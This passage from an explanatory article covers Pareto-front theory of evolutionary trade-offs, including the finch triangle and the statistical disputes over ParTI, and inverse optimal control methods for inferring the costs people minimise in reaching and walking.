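So $p$ is closer than $v$ to both archetypes and performs both tasks better. If $p$ lies beyond one end of the segment between $a$ and $b$, the archetype at that end is even better at both tasks. Every form off the segment is therefore dominated. On the segment, moving towards one archetype means moving away from the other, so every form there is Pareto optimal. If natural selection removes dominated forms, the surviving species should lie along the segment, with specialists at its ends.

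By the same reasoning, three tasks give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. These shapes are called polytopes. The number of corners depends on the number of tasks, so species facing three tasks should fall in a flat triangle even if biologists measure dozens of traits. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, relaxed the assumption about distance and found that the edges usually become slightly curved, except when performance is far more sensitive to some changes in form than to others.

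A species' place on the segment depends on how much each task matters where it lives. If fitness is a weighted sum, and performance at each task falls with the square of the distance from its archetype, the best form is $wa + (1-w)b$, as with the depot between two towns. But Shoval and colleagues assume only that fitness rises with performance at each task. If performance instead falls steeply near each archetype and then levels off, the front curves inward, and no weighted sum selects the forms in between. Intermediate species on a line are therefore evidence of Pareto optimality at most, not of a weighted sum.

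### The triangle of Darwin's finches

One data set in the 2012 paper covers six species of Galápagos ground finch. It records wing length, the length of the tarsus (a leg bone), and the length, depth and width of the beak. Each data point is the average for one species on one island. Two combinations of the logarithms of these five measurements account for 99% of the variation. The first mostly reflects the size of the bird, and the second mostly reflects the shape of its beak.

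The finches fill a roughly triangular region on a plot of these two combinations. To measure how closely the region fits a triangle, Shoval and colleagues divided the area of the smallest triangle around the points by the area of their convex hull. The ratio is 1 for a perfect triangle, and for the finches it was 1.07. They then made 10,000 random data sets by drawing each point's two coordinates independently from the observed values. None had a ratio as low as 1.07, so they reported a probability below 1 in 10,000 of getting such a close fit by chance.

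The species near the corners have different diets. The large ground finch eats large, hard seeds, the small ground finch eats small seeds, and the cactus finch feeds on cactus nectar and pollen when available. Species in between have mixed diets. The medium ground finch, for example, can live on many kinds of seed.

The finches' diets fit the theory, but they do not measure performance. Shoval and colleagues describe more direct tests. The theory would fail for the finches if a bird from the middle of the triangle cracked large seeds better than one near the large-seed corner, or if a mutant performed every task better than existing birds.

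### Triangles without a trade-off

The reported probability depends on treating the data points as independent. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "evolutionary trade-offs, pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"*, argued that this assumption probably fails in most of the examples, possibly all, making the results look more significant than they are. Finches of the same species resemble one another because they share ancestors. Suppose biologists measured three species on ten islands each. The thirty points would form three clusters, and a triangle would usually fit them well whatever had shaped the beaks. Shuffling the coordinates would break up the clusters, so the real data would look unusually triangular by comparison.

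*Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) argued that the theory was still well supported in new tests that avoided this problem. According to *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (Sun and Zhang, 2021), the reply tested the finches, which provide at most six independent points, by shuffling the original measurements. Two combinations of measurements explained less of the variation in the shuffled data than in the real data. Sun and Zhang object that almost any set of biological traits would pass this test, because traits tend to vary together. For example, a big bird usually has long wings and a big beak, whatever the reason for its size.

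Shoval's group later developed a program, ParTI, to find such polytopes. Sun and Zhang also tested this program on simulated traits that had not evolved towards any optimum. A sound test at the usual 5% level should find a significant polytope in about 5% of such data sets.

| Simulated data | Data sets with a significant polytope |
|---|---|
| 100 species on a random family tree | 75% |
| 100 species, all equally related | None |
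| One population with three partly separate groups | Over 95% |
| Unrelated individuals, one analysis | 4% |
| Unrelated individuals, best of 40 analyses | 81% |

The last row shows what happens if a researcher tries several ways of preparing the data and reports whichever gives a significant result. Forty independent tests, each with a 4% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 80% of the time.

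A result can be false even when every corner has a plausible task. In 72 of the 75 false results for related species, every corner had distinctive features, although those features had also evolved at random. Sun and Zhang analysed gene activity in 1,484 yeast strains, each of which had a different gene deleted and had not had a chance to adapt to the loss. ParTI found a triangle with corners that seemed to correspond to energy production, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis, but it found nearly the same triangle in 1,484 repeated measurements of ordinary yeast.

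Members of Shoval's group called these criticisms "baseless" in their reply. *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that swaps traits only between the closest relatives on the family tree, which preserves most of the effects of shared ancestry. The triangles for ammonite shells (p = 0.012) and for mammal body mass and lifespan (p = 0.024) remained significant. Adler and colleagues also suggest that the yeast triangle may be real, because small differences in growing conditions could trigger responses that evolved long ago. But the triangle was no longer significant when they analysed only the 703 deletion strains that clearly differed from ordinary yeast.

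The ammonites are the most convincing case. Mass extinctions twice left only a few genera, and each time their descendants filled the same triangle again. Shared ancestry does not easily explain this, although a limit on which shells can grow might. The evidence from the finches is weaker. Sun and Zhang report no significant triangle in the finches, mammals or ammonites under another test that accounts for the family tree. Adler and colleagues show that this test generates unrealistic trait values, sometimes more than ten times outside the real range, so its negative results mean little. But their reply gives no new result for the finches.

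The geometry is still valid despite these criticisms. If the assumptions hold, species that trade off three tasks should fall in a triangle. But a triangle does not establish a trade-off, because shared ancestry, separate populations and differences between batches of measurements can also produce triangles. A significant test result rules out only the kind of randomness used in the shuffling.

Researchers still use the method. *ParTIpy*, a newer version of the software, presents Pareto optimality as an assumption, which is more accurate than treating the polytope as proof of it. *Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes* describes an analysis that tested between five and two dimensions for each cell type and stopped at the first significant result. Four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Tests on the same data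 are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

### Inferring the costs of an arm movement

Movement scientists can repeat an experiment under conditions they choose, which removes the problem of shared ancestry. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked 20 people to look at a vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch it. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. The experiment let them touch the bar at any height because several theories that predict almost the same path to a fixed spot differ widely in their predictions for a bar.

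The researchers considered eight costs from earlier theories, including jerky hand movement, angular acceleration at the joints, and the mechanical energy used. They then used inverse optimal control, a method that searches for the costs a movement appears to minimise:

1. Choose a weight for each cost.
2. Calculate the movement with the lowest weighted cost from each starting posture, given the mechanics of the arm.
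3. Measure how far the calculated hand paths differ from the person's average paths.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

For 15 of the 20 people, the result was essentially a mixture of energy and joint smoothness (low acceleration or jerk at the joints). On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%.

These shares are easier to interpret than the weights, which depend on units. For one typical person, a cost with a sizeable weight contributed less than 1% of the total. But a cost's share does not measure its influence either. If every possible reach used some minimum amount of energy, that minimum would add to energy's share without affecting which reach was best.

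This comparison unfairly favours a mixture, because any single cost is a mixture whose other weights are zero, so the best mixture can never fit worse than the best single cost. To reduce this advantage, Berret and colleagues fixed the weights of energy and angular acceleration at a ratio of about 10 to 1 for everyone and compared this mixture with each cost alone. Some advantage remains because the ratio came from the same movements.

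| Costs minimised | Average error in where the finger touched the bar | Curvature of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothness | About 5 cm | Bent the wrong way from two postures |
| Energy | About 11 cm | Bent too far from the same two postures |
| Both | About 8 cm | Matched well |

The mixture matched the paths best overall, although smoothness alone better predicted where people touched the bar. The curvature results are the best evidence for a mixture because the predictions from the two costs were wrong in opposite directions and the real paths lay in between. However, the mixture's advantage may not extend to other tasks. In another reaching experiment, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports an average error of 5.5 cm for a mixture and 6.2 cm for a cost based only on the movement's geometry and timing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

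Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that lets the brain combine different objectives for each task could become impossible to refute. They suggest that objectives concerning the body, such as saving energy and moving smoothly, remain while the demands of the task vary.

### What a choice can reveal about the weights

Even an observer with perfect measurements who knows both objectives and the exact front can learn at most the ratio of the weights from one choice. A choice between the ends of a smooth, outward-curving front determines that ratio, but a choice at a corner gives only a range for it. Because only the ratios matter, Berret and colleagues could set one of their eight weights to 1 and search for the other seven.

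With three or more objectives, one choice may not determine even the ratios between the weights. Suppose a third town lies halfway along the road between the first two, and the company minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances from its depot to all three. The best site is the weighted average of the towns' positions. A depot at the halfway point could mean that only the middle town matters, that only the outer towns matter and count equally, or that all three count equally. The depot's location is a single number, which cannot determine the two independent ratios between three weights.

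The observer also has to list the objectives in advance, and an objective missing from the list cannot appear in the result. Suppose there are only the two original towns, at 0 and 1 km, but the company also wants to be near a port at 0.9 km. If it gives all three places equal weight, it builds the depot at 0.63 km. An observer who knows only about the towns will infer weights of 0.37 and 0.63 and get a perfect fit, although the company cares equally about both towns. The mistake would become visible if the port closed, because the company would then want the depot at 0.5 km, while the observer would expect no change.

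More observations help if they change the available trade-offs, as with the breeder's choices between dogs. Berret and colleagues therefore fitted all five postures together. For the same reason, trying the same weights on new people or tasks is a better test than a closer fit to the original data.

### Whether the weights hold for other people and postures

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) used data from two of the people in the bar experiment and let the weights change during the movement. With fixed weights, the average error in one person's joint angles was 10.4 degrees. Dividing the movement into eight stages, each with its own weights, reduced this error to 5.6 degrees. Weights learned from this person predicted the other person's movements to within about 8 degrees, but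 a separate set was learned for each starting posture.

In a larger analysis, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) looked for one set of changing weights that would work for everybody. They used seven candidate cost functions and data from 15 people in the same experiment. The table gives the average error over the five postures.

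| Weights | Average joint-angle error |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights from the earlier method | 15.7° |
| Changing weights for each person and posture | 9.7° |
| Changing weights for each person | 12.5° |
| Changing weights shared by everyone | 12.5° |

Shared weights reduced the error by about a fifth compared with fixed weights. The paper reports a 28% reduction, but the overall average used to calculate it is the same number as the result for a single posture in a different analysis.

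Giving each person their own weights was no more accurate than sharing one set, but giving each posture its own weights helped noticeably. This suggests that the people had similar priorities and that the list of costs leaves out something that depends on posture. The changing weights also make the model very flexible. The method allows a new set of weights for every two recorded moments, so a 0.7-second movement recorded 100 times a second would have 35 sets of seven weights. Using the same weights for 15 people and five postures limits this flexibility, but all the data still come from one task.

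The new analysis also differs from the old one on what people minimise. It found that joint acceleration dominated, especially near the start and end of the reach, while energy counted for little. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the earlier weights fitted so poorly that many other combinations would have done as well, and that these movements may not be enough to identify the role of energy. But part of the gap in accuracy comes from the choice of measure. Berret and colleagues fitted the shape of the hand's path, whereas the new method fitted joint angles and speeds and judged both sets of weights by joint angles. The two analyses of the same experiment therefore recovered different objectives, depending on how they measured the fit and whether they let the weights change.

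Results for walking are less encouraging. In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) studied two men whose strokes had weakened one side of the body. A leg has more muscles than a given movement needs, so the nervous system can divide the work among them in many ways. The researchers estimated the muscle forces from electrical activity and looked for the mixture of 15 candidate objectives that best reproduced them. They then tried each man's weights on the other man's corresponding leg.

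| Leg | Error with his own weights | Error with the other man's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First man, less affected | 178 N | 184 N |
| Second man, less affected | 205 N | 216 N |
| First man, affected | 213 N | 283 N |
| Second man, affected | 165 N | 257 N |

For the less affected legs, swapping the two men's weights raised the error by only 3% and 5%, although the weights looked very different. The first man's weights put 94% on keeping the most active muscle's activity low, while the second man's put 17% on that and 47% on a kind of average activity across all the muscles. Different weights can therefore describe nearly the same behaviour, so a difference in recovered weights is weak evidence that two people have different objectives.

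For the affected legs, swapping the weights raised the error by 33% and 56%, so the differences in weights did matter for prediction. The best mixtures for both affected legs gave most of the weight to limiting muscle power, which depends on how fast a muscle changes length. Bečanović and colleagues suggest a link with spasticity, a stiffness that increases when a muscle stretches quickly. The study had only two patients, one much more severely affected than the other, so it cannot separate the effects of the stroke from ordinary differences between people.
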